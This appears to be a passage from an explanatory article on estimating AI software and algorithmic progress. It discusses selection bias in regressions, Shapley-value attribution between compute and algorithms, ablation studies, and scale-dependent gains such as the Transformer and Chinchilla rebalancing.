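| Year | Laboratory | Compute if the stronger one spends more | Score | Compute if the stronger one spends less | Score |
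|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Weaker | 10²² | 30 | 10²³ | 40 |
| 2020 | Stronger | 10²³ | 45 | 10²² | 35 |
| 2022 | Weaker | 10²³ | 50 | 10²⁴ | 60 |
| 2022 | Stronger | 10²⁴ | 65 | 10²³ | 55 |

An analyst who sees only the dates, compute and scores will estimate the effect of compute by comparing the two laboratories within each year. If the stronger laboratory uses more compute, the comparison will show a 15-point higher score for ten times the compute. Average scores rise 20 points between 2020 and 2022 while compute rises tenfold, so the analyst attributes 15 points to compute and 5 to software. At 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute, those 5 points equal a 2.2x software gain over the two years, but the true gain is 10x.

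If the stronger laboratory spends less, ten times the compute is associated with only 5 extra points. The analyst then attributes 15 of the 20 points to software, which is a 1,000x gain at 5 points per tenfold increase. In both cases the regression fits all four models exactly, so the analyst can't detect the error from the fit.

Whitfill finds the same pattern in simulations that use the real dates and dataset sizes from the language-model study. When the true growth rate is 45 percent a year, the estimate is 16.5 percent if the correlation between data and method quality is 0.5, and 93 percent if it is −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

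The direction of the bias in practice is unclear. Laboratories that handle huge datasets well may also be good at algorithms, in which case published estimates are too low. But a laboratory with better methods can release a leading model while spending less than its rivals, as OpenAI did when GPT-5 matched Grok 4. If that is typical, the estimates are too high.

Whitfill's evidence for overestimation comes from comparing estimates of the exponent β. Experiments that hold the method fixed give about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' regression gives about 0.04. Since β is in the denominator of the ratio, replacing 0.04 with 0.37 makes the growth rate g about nine times smaller. Efficiency growth of 2.8x a year would become about 1.12x, and efficiency would double every six years instead of every eight months.

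Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and it is too weak to serve as a correction. It changes β but not β_year, although in Whitfill's derivation the bias distorts both. There, the bias changes how the yearly fall in loss is divided between data and time, but not the total fall. With the published coefficients, a true β of 0.37 would make β_year negative if training sets had grown by more than about 12 percent a year. Training sets grew far faster than that, so the selection effect could explain the whole gap only if methods had been getting worse.

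Part of the gap must therefore have another cause. One may be that the regression has no floor, so its exponent describes the whole loss, while the experimental exponent describes only the loss above L₀. Ho and colleagues doubt this because adding a floor hardly changed their exponents, but the floor they estimated was about zero, so this was a weak test. They suggest instead that the cause is the range of their data. About 80 percent of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, a range in which scaling laws with very different exponents have similar slopes.

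The underlying criticism still holds, because it applies to almost any estimate that relies on models developers chose to train. Whitfill suggests running experiments or finding something that changed how much compute laboratories had without affecting their methods.

### Estimating the value of compute separately

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues deal with part of the problem by estimating the value of compute first. They use their combined capability scale, which Epoch AI keeps up to date, with different units, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Their formula is:

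capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k is the gain in capability for each unit of ln(compute), and b measures the quality of the model's software. The slope is estimated within families of models that one developer trained at several sizes with the same algorithms and data, so differences in method between laboratories can't distort it. Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families, with four models each, had enough data for this estimate.

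They then use the average k, 0.168, to calculate b for every model. Among models at the frontier of capability, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. That yearly rise has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This is their main estimate of yearly software progress, and it depends heavily on k.

| How they estimated k | k | Software progress per year (95% interval) |
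|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 only | 0.12 | 20x (7x–50x) |
| LLaMA only | 0.18 | 5x (2x–10x) |
| LLaMA 2 only | 0.20 | 4x (1x–10x) |
| All models together, ignoring the date | 0.22 | 2.7x (1.1x–6.5x) |
| All models together, with a term for the date | about 0.12 | 20x (7x–40x) |

The last row uses ordinary least squares to estimate k and yearly progress at the same time. The k in that row follows from Ho and colleagues' estimates of 20x and 0.37 capability units a year. The row above it attributes all improvement over time to compute, so its k is too high and its rate of yearly progress too low. Adding the date to the regression removes that bias, but compute rose over time, which Ho and colleagues say makes the two effects hard to separate.

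The implied k of 0.12 is below the family average, as it would be if developers with better methods tended to use less compute. But it matches the k of the LLaMA 3.1 family, and twelve models from one company aren't enough to settle the question. The paper expresses suspicion of the LLaMA 3.1 result because its k is so much lower than the others, but reports no good reason to exclude it.

Even with k estimated separately, a change in b may reflect which company happened to be at the frontier that year, and the formula still assumes that better methods raise capability equally at every scale.

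### What to report instead of a single number

Anson Ho, first author of both language-model studies, later surveyed the literature for Epoch AI. The error bars on the pretraining estimates together span about 1.1x to 300x a year. Besides the estimates above, the survey includes a statistical model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), which gives 3x a year (interval 2x to 40x), and a same-score comparison by Scher (2025), whose overall judgement was 20x (80 percent interval 2x to 200x).

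The best guess of 10x a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 50x, comes from this survey and is Ho's personal judgement, which Ho admits might change from day to day. It allows for post-training, which none of the pretraining estimates fully captures. Ho calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of the 2024 paper.

Ho still thinks that progress of several times a year is likely, because different approaches all suggest it. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but less than it seems, because most of them rely on the same kind of public data, and a tendency for better laboratories to spend less on compute would inflate several of the estimates at once. The evidence is strong enough to reject the idea that software hardly matters, but not strong enough to distinguish 3x a year from 10x.

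An analyst should therefore give a range and state which measure of performance, which years and what range of training compute it covers, and whether it includes better data and post-training. Others can check and use a claim like "Pretraining software efficiency, measured by loss on Wikipedia text, grew about 3x a year from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range from 1.5x to 64x." The range should include uncertainty about the formula, because an interval from a single formula is far too narrow.

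The analyst should also report the slope behind each rate of software progress, which measures how much capability rises with compute. In the Rosetta Stone study, the LLaMA 2 slope of 0.20 goes with a software contribution of 0.26 capability units a year, which implies software progress of 4x a year. The LLaMA 3.1 slope of 0.12 goes with a contribution of 0.40, which implies 20x. Yet if compute grows 4x a year, total capability rises by 0.54 units a year in the first case and 0.57 in the second, both close to the observed 0.55.

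A forecaster who combined the 20x rate with the 0.20 slope would predict 0.88 units a year, about 60 percent too fast. When each rate is paired with its own slope, the two estimates give different forecasts only if compute departs from its past trend. If compute stopped growing, the first estimate would predict 0.26 units a year and the second 0.40.

The forecast should then be calculated across the whole range. With training compute growing 4x a year, a thousandfold increase in effective compute takes 3.3 years if software efficiency grows 2x a year, 1.9 years at 10x and 1.3 years at 50x. A 25-fold disagreement about the yearly rate therefore changes the date by two years. If compute stayed flat, the same increase would take 10 years at 2x and 1.8 years at 50x, so the uncertainty about software matters most in forecasts of a compute slowdown.

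## Turning estimates into percentage shares

Researchers usually express software progress as a rate, such as 3x a year, but many readers want a percentage, such as "60 percent of the improvement came from compute". To convert a rate into a percentage, an analyst has to decide how to credit gains that need both compute and algorithms, because each often makes the other more useful.

### Dividing a gain that needs both inputs

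In an invented example, a developer can give an old model more compute, better algorithms or both, with these scores:

| | Old algorithms | New algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Old compute | 20 | 30 |
| New compute | 50 | 80 |

Together the two upgrades add 60 points. If an analyst adds compute first, compute is credited with 30 points (from 20 to 50) and algorithms with the other 30 (from 50 to 80), an even split. If the analyst adds algorithms first, algorithms are credited with only 10 points, or 17 percent, and compute with 50 points, or 83 percent. Neither order matches history better, since developers improved both at the same time.

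The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages each input's contribution over every possible order. Compute gets (30 + 50)/2 = 40 points, or 67 percent, and algorithms get (30 + 10)/2 = 20 points, or 33 percent. With three inputs there are six orders. Erdil and Besiroglu use Shapley values in their study of image classifiers, partly because the shares always add up to the whole gain.

A shorter calculation gives the same result. Compute alone adds 30 points and algorithms alone add 10, so 20 of the 60 points appear only when the developer has both. The Shapley value gives each input half of those 20 points. This equal split is a convention, and no experiment could show it to be wrong.

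Without the extra compute, the score would be 30, so 83 percent of the gain (50 of the 60 points) would disappear, even though compute's share is 67 percent. Without the new algorithms, half the gain would disappear. These two losses add up to 133 percent because each includes the points that need both inputs. The 83 percent is the relevant figure for estimating how much of the gain a cap on compute would have prevented.

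The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the inputs. If a gain needs both new compute and new algorithms, and neither does anything alone, each gets half the credit. If the analyst splits the algorithms into a new architecture and a new optimizer, and the gain needs both of these as well as the compute, each of the three gets a third. The total share for algorithms then rises from 50 to 67 percent, although the models are the same.

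Dividing credit is even harder when one input leads a company to buy more of another. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, attributes about 80 percent of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI assistance. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that more productive researchers give a company a reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and calculates that counting this compute separately lowers AI's share to less than 50 percent. But if Anthropic bought the compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, one could still credit AI with the results.

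### Shares of log effective compute

The shares don't depend on which factor is counted first if the analyst splits the growth in the logarithm of effective compute. Suppose training compute grew 1,000x and software efficiency grew 10x. Effective compute then grew 10,000x, or four factors of ten. Three came from compute and one from software, so their shares are 75 and 25 percent. Comparing the raw multiples would be misleading, because 1,000 is 100 times as large as 10, but compute contributed only three times as much as software on the log scale.

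Ho and colleagues make this calculation in their study of language models. Their extrapolated 22,000-fold software gain, multiplied by the million-fold growth in training compute, gives a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute. They attribute slightly under two-thirds of this rise to compute. Their rounded factors give 58 percent, because compute contributes 6 orders of magnitude and software contributes 4.3.

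They divide the software gain in the same way. They estimate that moving from earlier designs to the Transformer was equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute, with a 95 percent interval from 3.3x to 45.7x. On a log scale, 7.2x is about 20 percent of a 22,000-fold gain, and the ends of the interval correspond to 12 and 38 percent.

Uncertainty about the rate of software progress carries over into software's share. If training compute grows 4x a year and software efficiency grows 2x, software's share is 33 percent. The share rises to 62 percent if software efficiency grows 10x, and to 74 percent if it grows 50x. Anson Ho's 80 percent interval for software progress covers this whole range, so either compute or software could have contributed more.

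Software's share of progress can fall even when algorithms are improving as fast as before. If software efficiency grows 3x a year throughout, while compute growth rises from 2x to 5x a year, software's share falls from 61 to 41 percent.

The calculation assumes that a new method is equally valuable at every scale. If the method gives a 2x gain at the old amount of compute and a 10x gain at the new amount, its share again depends on the order in which the changes are added. It gets 8 percent of the logarithmic gain if it is added first and 25 percent if it is added last.

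### Published shares of improvement

In image classification, Epoch AI attributes roughly 45 percent of progress to more compute, 45 percent to better algorithms and 10 percent to more data. These figures summarise Erdil and Besiroglu's Shapley analysis, which compares pairs of well-known models. They predicted each model's accuracy with their regression, then swapped in the newer model's compute, data and publication year one at a time, in every order. "Data" means the number of different images in the training set, which can grow without adding compute if the developer makes fewer passes through it.

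Ho and colleagues did the same for language models, dividing the predicted reduction in perplexity among larger models, more training data, better use of parameters and better use of data. The table's last column combines the two kinds of better use, and its first three rows come from Erdil and Besiroglu. RNNs and LSTMs are types of language model that came before the Transformer.

| Older and newer model | More compute or larger model | More data | Better algorithms |
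|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 29% | No change | 71% |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 44% | 15% | 42% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 13% | 47% | 41% |
| RNN (2012) to GPT-3 | 49% | 32% | 19% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 49% | 46% | 5% |

In the language-model study, 60–95 percent of the gains came from scaling and 5–40 percent from algorithms. In its summary, Epoch AI counts both compute and training data as scaling. The comparable figure for image classifiers is therefore about 55 percent, the sum of the shares for compute and data.

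The range from 60 to 95 percent shows how much the result varies between pairs of models, and is not a confidence interval. The share for algorithms is smaller in most later comparisons. Ho and colleagues think the most likely reason is that spending on compute grew faster than before. They doubt that innovation slowed after the Transformer, because their estimated rate of algorithmic progress did not clearly fall after 2018.

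Both studies use publication date as a proxy for algorithmic progress, so the last column also includes the effect of better data. The regressions' other weaknesses, such as the selection bias Whitfill describes, also affect the shares.

Erdil and Besiroglu checked whether the shares depended on the scale used to measure performance. A gain in accuracy from 90 to 95 percent may represent more progress than a gain from 50 to 55, so they repeated the analysis with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of accuracy to error rate, which stretches out differences near 0 and 100 percent. No share changed by more than about three percentage points.

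### Shares of time saved at work

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) attributes 56 percent of the yearly improvement in the time AI saves on professional work to compute and 44 percent to algorithms. Merali randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use one of 13 language models or no AI on tasks that took about 26 minutes on average.

The calculation has three steps:

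1. A regression on release date shows the logarithm of task time falling by 0.083 for each year of model progress.
2. A separate regression on training compute shows it falling by 0.0608 for each tenfold increase. Compute grew about 6.1x a year among these models, which makes 0.048 a year.
3. Subtracting 0.048 from 0.083 leaves 0.035, which Merali attributes to algorithms.

These rounded numbers give 58 and 42 percent, and Merali's discussion uses that split instead of the one in the abstract. The difference between the two splits is tiny compared with the uncertainty. The p-value for the effect of compute is about 0.31, which implies a standard error nearly as large as the estimate. A 95 percent interval for compute's contribution runs from below zero to well above the total of 0.083, so the experiment can't rule out a share of 0 or 100 percent.

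The regression on compute in the second step also leaves out release date, so its estimate of compute's effect may include some of the effect of better algorithms. The remainder in the third step isn't a pure measure of algorithms either because, as Merali notes, it includes users learning to work with AI.

People who used the models got grades of about 4.35 on a seven-point scale whichever model they had, so there was no gain in quality to divide into percentage shares. When the models did the analytical and writing tasks alone, their grades rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

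### The "secret sauce" study

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, ask whether leading developers have private methods that others lack. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and fitted this formula:

log-odds of score = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

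The data is divided into three periods of roughly a year, and the period effect is the same for every model released in the same period, so it measures progress shared by the whole field. The developer effect, called "secret sauce", measures how much better or worse a company's models perform than expected from their compute and release date. The residual is the part specific to an individual model.

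The estimated β is 0.789, so a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds. The last period's effect is 0.692 higher than the first's, so the shared progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so this is roughly 3.5x a year, well within the range of other estimates. But the middle period's effect is already 0.702 higher than the first's, so all of the measured progress had occurred by then.

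Differences between developers are larger. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's 2.3 times. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are too imprecise to show any advantage over small developers. Even within a company, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. These factors are residuals, so they also include the effects of better data, distillation and training aimed at the benchmark.

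#### Shares of the variation between models

Mertens and colleagues then split R², the share of the variation in scores that the formula explains. An input's contribution is the rise in R² when the analyst adds it to the regression, averaged over every order. *qshap* (2026) gives the general formula:

share of input j = sum over S of w(S) × (R² with S and j − R² with S)

w(S) = |S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! / p!

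S is any set of inputs other than j, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and p is the total number of inputs. With compute, period and developer as the three inputs, the weight is 1/3 when j comes first, 1/6 for each of the two cases where one other input comes before it, and 1/3 when j comes last.

Compute explains 32 percent of the variation among all 809 models, and 45 percent among the 122 from major developers. Shared progress explains only 3–10 percent, depending on the sample. In the full sample, 47 percent remains unexplained, partly because many models are variants of the same base model. On the main leaderboard, 211 base models account for 770 entries. A variant is generally assigned its base model's token count, so compute can't explain score differences between variants of the same base in the formula.

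The 3–10 percent is the share of variation among models that algorithms explain, which can be much smaller than their share of progress over time. Suppose developers release one small and one large model each year and never increase the compute for either. The small model scores 30 in the first year and 40 in the second, and the large one scores 60 and then 70. Compute explains 90 percent of the variance among the four scores and the year explains 10 percent, yet all of the improvement over time came from software. In the real data, models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th, so a 7.5-fold software gain explains little of the variation.

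#### The frontier and small efficient models

The most widely quoted result is from Mertens and colleagues, who found that scale explained 77 percent of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the top model in their first period, and 88 percent of the performance of GPT-4.5, the top model in their last. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a summary from their research group, puts scale's share of frontier performance at 80 to 90 percent.

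These are shares of each model's level of performance. Such a share depends on what the analyst treats as zero, and a logarithmic scale of compute has no natural zero. An appendix divides the improvement between the two models, and also compares the first model from a major developer to score at least 15 percent with the smallest one to do so. The contributions are in log-odds, with small rounding differences:

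| Source of the change | Frontier: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Small models: Flan UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute accounts for 116 percent of the improvement, because GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute, date and developer would predict. Among small models, the score rose slightly even though compute fell 50-fold, because shared progress and developers' own methods offset the drop, contributing about equally. Percentage shares are not meaningful for that comparison because the total change in score is close to zero.

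The 50-fold reduction may also be too large. Minitron 4B's recorded compute of 10^21.4 FLOP is enough to train a four-billion-parameter model on only about 100 billion tokens. Nvidia made the model by shrinking a larger one and using distillation, so the figure seems to leave out the compute used to train the larger model.

The frontier result also depends on a doubtful estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. OpenAI hasn't published the figure, and Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP, four times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, the highest in its database. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth as much compute as they assumed, and the rest of the regression stayed the same, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1 and the individual model's would rise from −1.3 to −0.5. GPT-4.5 may look inefficient mainly because its compute estimate is too high.

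Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates, which made DeepSeek V3 the top model of the last period. Compute was still the largest contributor, at +1.5, but shared progress stayed at +0.7, so the relative importance of shared progress roughly doubled. The appendix gives a total of +2.5 for this comparison too, but the two scores imply about 1.8 and the parts add up to 1.2. That total is therefore not a sound basis for a percentage.

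The slope also varies with model size. Among the 61 largest models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.467 to the log-odds, compared with 1.096 among the 61 smallest. The period effect for the large models is 0.799, which implies shared progress of 10^(0.799/0.467), or 51x, instead of 7.5x. With this slope, the extra compute between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 would explain about 1.7 of the 2.5 points, or 68 percent. Compute explains most of the gain under either slope, but we can't tell from 61 models whether software's share was small or substantial.

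The study excludes ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because their scores also depend on computation used while answering. When they are included, frontier progress appears less dependent on scale, though compute still contributes most. Including them also raises the estimate of shared progress on a competition mathematics test from 7.5x to 11x.

The main regression alone yields at least four percentages for compute. Compute explains 32 percent of the variation among all models, 88 percent of GPT-4.5's level of performance and 116 percent of the improvement at the frontier. It also accounts for 81 percent of the growth in log effective compute, leaving out the developer and model effects, because compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold while shared software efficiency grew 7.5-fold. The 32 percent figure helps to predict which of two models will score higher. Of the four,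 the 81 percent figure is closest to what a forecaster needs, provided the software gain is the same at every scale.

### Checking a published percentage

1. Find out what the analyst divided. It may be benchmark points, log-odds, perplexity, time saved, the variation between models or log effective compute.
2. Look at which models or dates mark the start and end. In image classification, changing the pair moves the share for algorithms from 25 to 71 percent.
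3. See how the analyst credited gains that need both inputs, and how many inputs the analyst listed separately.
4. Check whether "compute" includes more training data, and what else is in the remainder that the analyst calls "algorithms".
5. Look for an interval around the effect of compute. If it includes zero, as in Merali's experiment, the percentage says almost nothing.
6. For a forecast, use the growth rates of compute and software, with the slope that goes with them, because a percentage share doesn't reveal how fast either one is growing.

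## Retraining old methods to measure each innovation

Regressions use a model's publication date as a stand-in for the quality of its algorithms, so they can't show which algorithms mattered. Epoch AI illustrates the problem with GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. If software efficiency grew 10x a year, it grew nearly a million-fold between the two, yet their designs don't look very different.

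Researchers can look for the missing factor by rebuilding an old training method, swapping in newer parts, and measuring how much compute each version needs to reach the same loss. Because they decide how much compute each version gets, they avoid the selection bias that Whitfill describes. But few people can afford to train large models with methods they know to be worse, so the public experiments use very small models and depend on extrapolation.

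### Changing one part at a time

An ablation removes or reverts one component to measure what it contributed:

1. Train a baseline model with current methods and record its loss throughout training.
2. Put back the older version of one component, retune the learning rate, and train again.
3. Choose a loss that both runs reach.
4. Divide the compute the older version needed by the compute the newer one needed.

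The result is the component's compute-equivalent gain at that loss. If the old method was trained at only a few sizes, the researcher has to estimate its loss between them, which can introduce errors. According to *LeRoPE* (2026), which tests a new way for models to keep track of word order, drawing straight lines between results for sizes that are a factor of ten or more apart overestimates the gain. The true loss curve lies below such a line, so the old method looks worse than it is.

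Developers use the same calculation to choose what goes into a new model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing each change to the pretraining recipe on models with about 300 million to 6 billion parameters. The developers kept a change only if it reliably saved compute across those sizes and didn't harm stability or later test results.

Changes that save time without saving operations don't count in this calculation. FlashAttention, for example, rearranges part of a model's arithmetic to suit a chip's memory. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, it cut the training time of a 110-million-parameter model from 484 to 320 minutes, but its compute-equivalent gain was 1.0, meaning no gain. This omission may not matter much for small models. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* examines a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and attributes almost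 all of the algorithmic gains to fewer operations.

### Small gains from most components

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used retraining to look for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated. They compared three kinds of model:

- The Modern Transformer has the components that became standard by about 2023.
- The Retro Transformer puts back four older components, which makes it similar to the original design of 2017.
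- The LSTM, the older kind of network, reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward, whereas a Transformer can look directly at all the earlier tokens in its window.

All three trained on the same collection of web text, with the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). For the ablations, Gundlach and colleagues changed one component at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that all versions achieved.

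| Older component | Newer component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals after each layer's main calculation | Rescaling them before it | 1.87x |
| SGD, a simple rule for adjusting parameters | AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter | 1.67x |
| Sinusoidal position encoding (marks where each token stands) | Rotary position encoding | 1.44x |
| GeLU activation (a function applied inside each layer) | SwiGLU activation | 1.17x |
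| Layer normalization (a way of rescaling signals) | RMSNorm, a simpler version | 1.09x |
| Other learning-rate schedules | Cosine schedule | Under 1.05x |

At the widely cited rate of 2.8x a year, the largest of these gains equals only about seven months of progress. Some of these components also have benefits that the table doesn't measure. For example, RMSNorm and better learning-rate schedules make training more stable.

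### Why the gains don't multiply

If each component saved compute independently, the total gain would be the product of the separate gains. For the four differences between the Retro and Modern Transformers, the product is 3.55x, but Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of only 1.33x when they compared the two complete models. For the whole move from the LSTM to the Modern Transformer, they predicted 21.7x by multiplying the individual estimates but measured 7.9x.

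They suggest that an old component in a modern model may be like a Model T engine in a modern car, which might work worse than it did in a Model T because the rest of the car isn't built for it. The old component may therefore do more damage than it did in its original setting, which makes the newer component look more valuable than it was.

To divide the smaller total among the components, they shrink the logarithm of every gain by the same proportion. The logarithm of rotary encoding's 1.44x gain is 29 percent of the logarithm of 3.55, so rotary encoding gets 29 percent of the logarithm of 1.33, a gain of only 1.09x. This way of dividing the total is a convention, like the Shapley value's equal split.

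The size of the shortfall depends on how one measures the complete models. The 1.33x and 7.9x come from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Comparing individual training runs instead gives 2.7x and 5.9x, which makes the shortfall among the four Transformer components much smaller.

The shortfall is also small in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, which tested two versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. In the smaller model, layer normalization gave a gain of 1.84x, rotary encoding 1.87x and FlashAttention 1.06x. The product of these gains was 3.65x, and the measured gain from combining them was 3.48x. In the larger model, the product was 1.92x and the measured gain was 1.80x. Multiplying separate gains can therefore be nearly right or badly wrong, and an analyst can't know which without training a model that combines the innovations.

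### A gain that grows with compute

Small gains at small scale leave most of the 22,000x unexplained, so Gundlach and colleagues asked whether some innovations help more in larger training runs. They trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs with up to about 20 million, on 40 tokens per parameter. By the usual rule of thumb, the largest Transformer used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly a millionth of GPT-3's training compute.

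They then fitted a scaling law to the best results of each kind of model at each compute budget. With a floor of 1.9 in every case, the laws are:

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Retro Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

Modern Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The Transformers' exponents are larger than the LSTM's, so each tenfold increase in compute reduces a Transformer's loss by more. As compute grows, the LSTM needs an increasingly large multiple of the Transformer's compute to reach the same loss. If the exponents were equal, the curves would be parallel on a log scale and the compute-equivalent gain would be the same at every size.

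Setting the LSTM's loss equal to the Retro Transformer's gives the gain as a function of the Transformer's compute:

f(C) = 0.000077 × C^0.328

The exponent 0.328 is 0.089/0.067 − 1. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.328, or 2.1.

| Retro Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Compute an LSTM would need | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14x |
| 10¹⁷ | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ | 29x |
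| 10²⁰ | 2.8 × 10²² | 280x |
| 10²² | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,300x |

Only the first row is close to the range of the experiments. The gain also depends on which model's compute is held fixed. A Transformer with 10²² FLOP matches an LSTM with 1,300 times as much compute, but if the LSTM's compute is fixed at 10²² FLOP instead, the gain is only about 220 times. Both figures come from the same two curves, so papers that report a gain need to state which model's compute it refers to.

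The choice between SGD and AdamW hardly affected the exponent, and Gundlach and colleagues simplify by treating the difference between the Retro and Modern Transformers as constant too. Taken at face value, exponents of 0.089 and 0.093 imply that the Modern Transformer's advantage nearly doubles between 10¹⁶ and 10²² FLOP.

Gains can also shrink as models grow. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, the gain from rotary encoding fell from 1.87x in the smaller model to 1.35x in the larger one, while two methods that had needed more compute than the baseline in the smaller model needed close to the same amount in the larger one. The paper tested only two sizes, with a fixed number of training steps, so this is weak evidence of a trend. The size of a gain also depends on the loss at which it is measured. In the larger model, rotary encoding ended with a much lower loss than layer normalization (3.40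 against 3.50), but its gain was smaller because gains were measured at the baseline's final loss of 3.54.

### What Chinchilla rebalancing changed

The other important scale-dependent innovation is Chinchilla's better balance between model size and training tokens. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in training compute (C) into a larger model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow about equally fast.

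Later researchers traced the mistake largely to how Kaplan and colleagues ran their small experiments and counted the models' parameters. The count left out embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into numbers, which makes up a much larger share of small models than of large ones. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports similar evidence from Transformers with two layers. Kaplan and colleagues also used the same warm-up period, during which the learning rate rises from near zero, for models of every size.

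Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much extra compute Kaplan's rule requires, without training any models. They assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, known as the Chinchilla law, was correct and used it to predict the loss under each recommendation. With 10²³ FLOP, their formulas for Kaplan's rule give a model of about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens, with a predicted loss of 2.12. The best division under the Chinchilla law is about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens, which lowers the predicted loss to 2.00. A model that divided its compute this well could reach 2.12 with about one-seventh of the compute.

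At 10¹⁹ FLOP the two rules give almost the same loss, so switching saves no compute. The saving grows to about 3.4x at 10²² FLOP and 18x at 10²⁴. The mistake wasted little compute until training runs became large, which helps explain why nobody corrected it for two years. Ho and colleagues had estimated a smaller saving of 2–4x at the frontier.

### Adding up to 3,360x

The latest version of the paper, from November 2026, extrapolates a total gain of 3,360x between 2012 and 2023. It has three parts:

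| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352x | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6x | 12% |

These values come from the fitted curves at about 10²² FLOP. At that scale, the Retro Transformer has a 1,300x advantage over the LSTM when both balance model size and training data well. Dividing by 3.7, because Kaplan's rule requires 3.7x as much compute, leaves about 352x. The last row combines the 1.33x difference between the Retro and Modern Transformers with an assumed 2x for mixture of experts, which uses only some of the model's parameters on each token.

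Earlier versions of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave a larger total. The abstract for the 2026 ICML conference gives 6,930x, and that figure still appears in some passages of the November version.

The total of 3,360x is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000x, but 81 percent as large on a log scale. It amounts to 2.1x a year over eleven years. The comparison somewhat understates the gap, because Ho and colleagues extrapolated from 2014, not 2012. Their rate of 2.8x a year would give more than 80,000x over the same eleven years.

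The 2x for mixture of experts may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a 7x gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20x at 10²⁰, with both gains growing with compute. A commenter on *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* estimates 3x or 6x, depending on what fraction of the parameters is active, when each design is trained on its optimal amount of data. Replacing 2x with 7x would raise the total to nearly 12,000x, and 20x would raise it to about 34,000x. Because the total depends so much on which estimate is used for this one component, a result close to 22,000x wouldn't confirm Ho and colleagues' estimate.

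Ho and colleagues couldn't tell from their data whether algorithmic gains grew with compute. They warned that their extrapolation ignored this possibility. They also tried formulas in which the scaling exponents changed over time, but these predicted the held-out models about as well as the formula they chose. Their 7.2x estimate for the Transformer came from a formula in which the architecture lowered loss by the same proportion at every scale, rather than making loss fall faster with scale. Any benefit that grew as training runs got larger could therefore be counted as progress over time.

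### Growth that depends on the reference method

Suppose developers keep training Modern Transformers with mixture of experts, using more compute each year but never changing the method. Gundlach and colleagues find that the software efficiency of these models grows about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM. The models stay twice as efficient as a dense Transformer, which uses all of its parameters on every token, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero.

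The 63 percent annual growth in efficiency comes from growth in compute. The paper assumes that compute at the frontier grows 4.2x a year, and 4.2^0.328 is 1.6. The Modern Transformer's slightly larger exponent would give about 1.75. If compute stopped growing, this growth in efficiency would stop too, even though the same algorithms would still be available.

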